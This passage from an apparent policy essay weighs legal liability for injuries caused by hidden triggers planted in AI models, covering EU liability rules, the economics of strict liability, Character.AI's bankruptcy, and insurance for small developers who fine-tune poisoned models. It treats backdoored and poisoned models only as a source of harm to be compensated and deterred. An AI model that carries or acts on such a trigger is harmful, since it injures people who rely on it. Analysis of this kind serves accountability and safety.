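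Kokalari's argument is incomplete, because fines under the AI Act don't compensate anyone. But the phone charger is a poor example of the gap in the law, because the new product-liability directive already covers software that injures someone. The directive doesn't cover some other losses, such as stolen money and discrimination, or harm from models that aren't yet on the market. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development, which would address harm from models not yet on the market.

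Reviving the 2022 text wouldn't be enough for many victims of a hidden trigger. The text would have helped them get evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had led to the AI system's output, but victims would still have had to establish the fault. A provider that had filtered its data, scanned its model and limited its access could have avoided paying, even if someone had planted the trigger.

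### Would strict liability make companies more careful?

The main argument for strict liability is that it rewards precautions no regulator would think to require. Suppose triggers in a company's products cause $20 million of harm a year on average, and a new check that costs $3 million a year would halve that. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm, so the check would save it $7 million a year after costs. If the company pays only when it has been careless, and no court would expect such an unusual check, it would spend the $3 million without reducing its liability.

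Strict liability also gives a company less reason to avoid scanning for triggers, because evidence that it knew about one matters less when liability doesn't depend on fault. But the company may still want to delete a model after an accident, so strict liability works properly only if the law also requires the company to keep the evidence.

The argument assumes that the company can pay. Character.AI, the company in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in October. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and mentions high development costs. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive blaming "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The case therefore doesn't show that lawsuits alone can bankrupt an AI company. A product can also outlive the company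 that made it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) expects Character.AI's technology to continue under licence. If that technology contained a trigger, later victims would need a claim against the new owner or licensee.

Insurance can cover moderate losses that a company can't pay. Neither insurance nor lawsuits would be adequate for a catastrophe, so regulators would still have to limit in advance what the most dangerous systems can do.

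If no scan can reveal a trigger, holding the company liable won't help it find one. The company can still give an agent less access, keep the model out of hospitals, or charge enough to cover the risk. Over several years, it can also pay for research into better scanners, as the court in *Beshada* hoped. But if the company could neither find a trigger nor make it less harmful, liability only moves the loss from the victim to the company, which may still be fair but doesn't improve safety.

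Suppose a small developer with revenue of $200,000 a year fine-tunes a downloaded model, and a trigger in that model causes a $5 million injury. The claim equals 25 years of revenue, and the developer had no way to check the original training data. If the chance of such a claim is 1 in 1,000 each year, insurance should cost about $5,000 plus the insurer's expenses, which the developer could afford. If the chance is 1 in 20, the same coverage should cost about $250,000 plus expenses, which is more than the developer's annual revenue.

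An exemption for small companies would leave the injured person with the $5 million loss. It would also encourage large developers to sell their riskiest products through small companies with few assets. A better rule would let the small company recover the money from the commercial supplier of the poisoned model, and would base the required insurance on the harm a product could do. A tool that only suggests wording for emails would then need very little insurance, while a five-person company whose agent can change patients' prescriptions would need as much as a large company with a similar agent.
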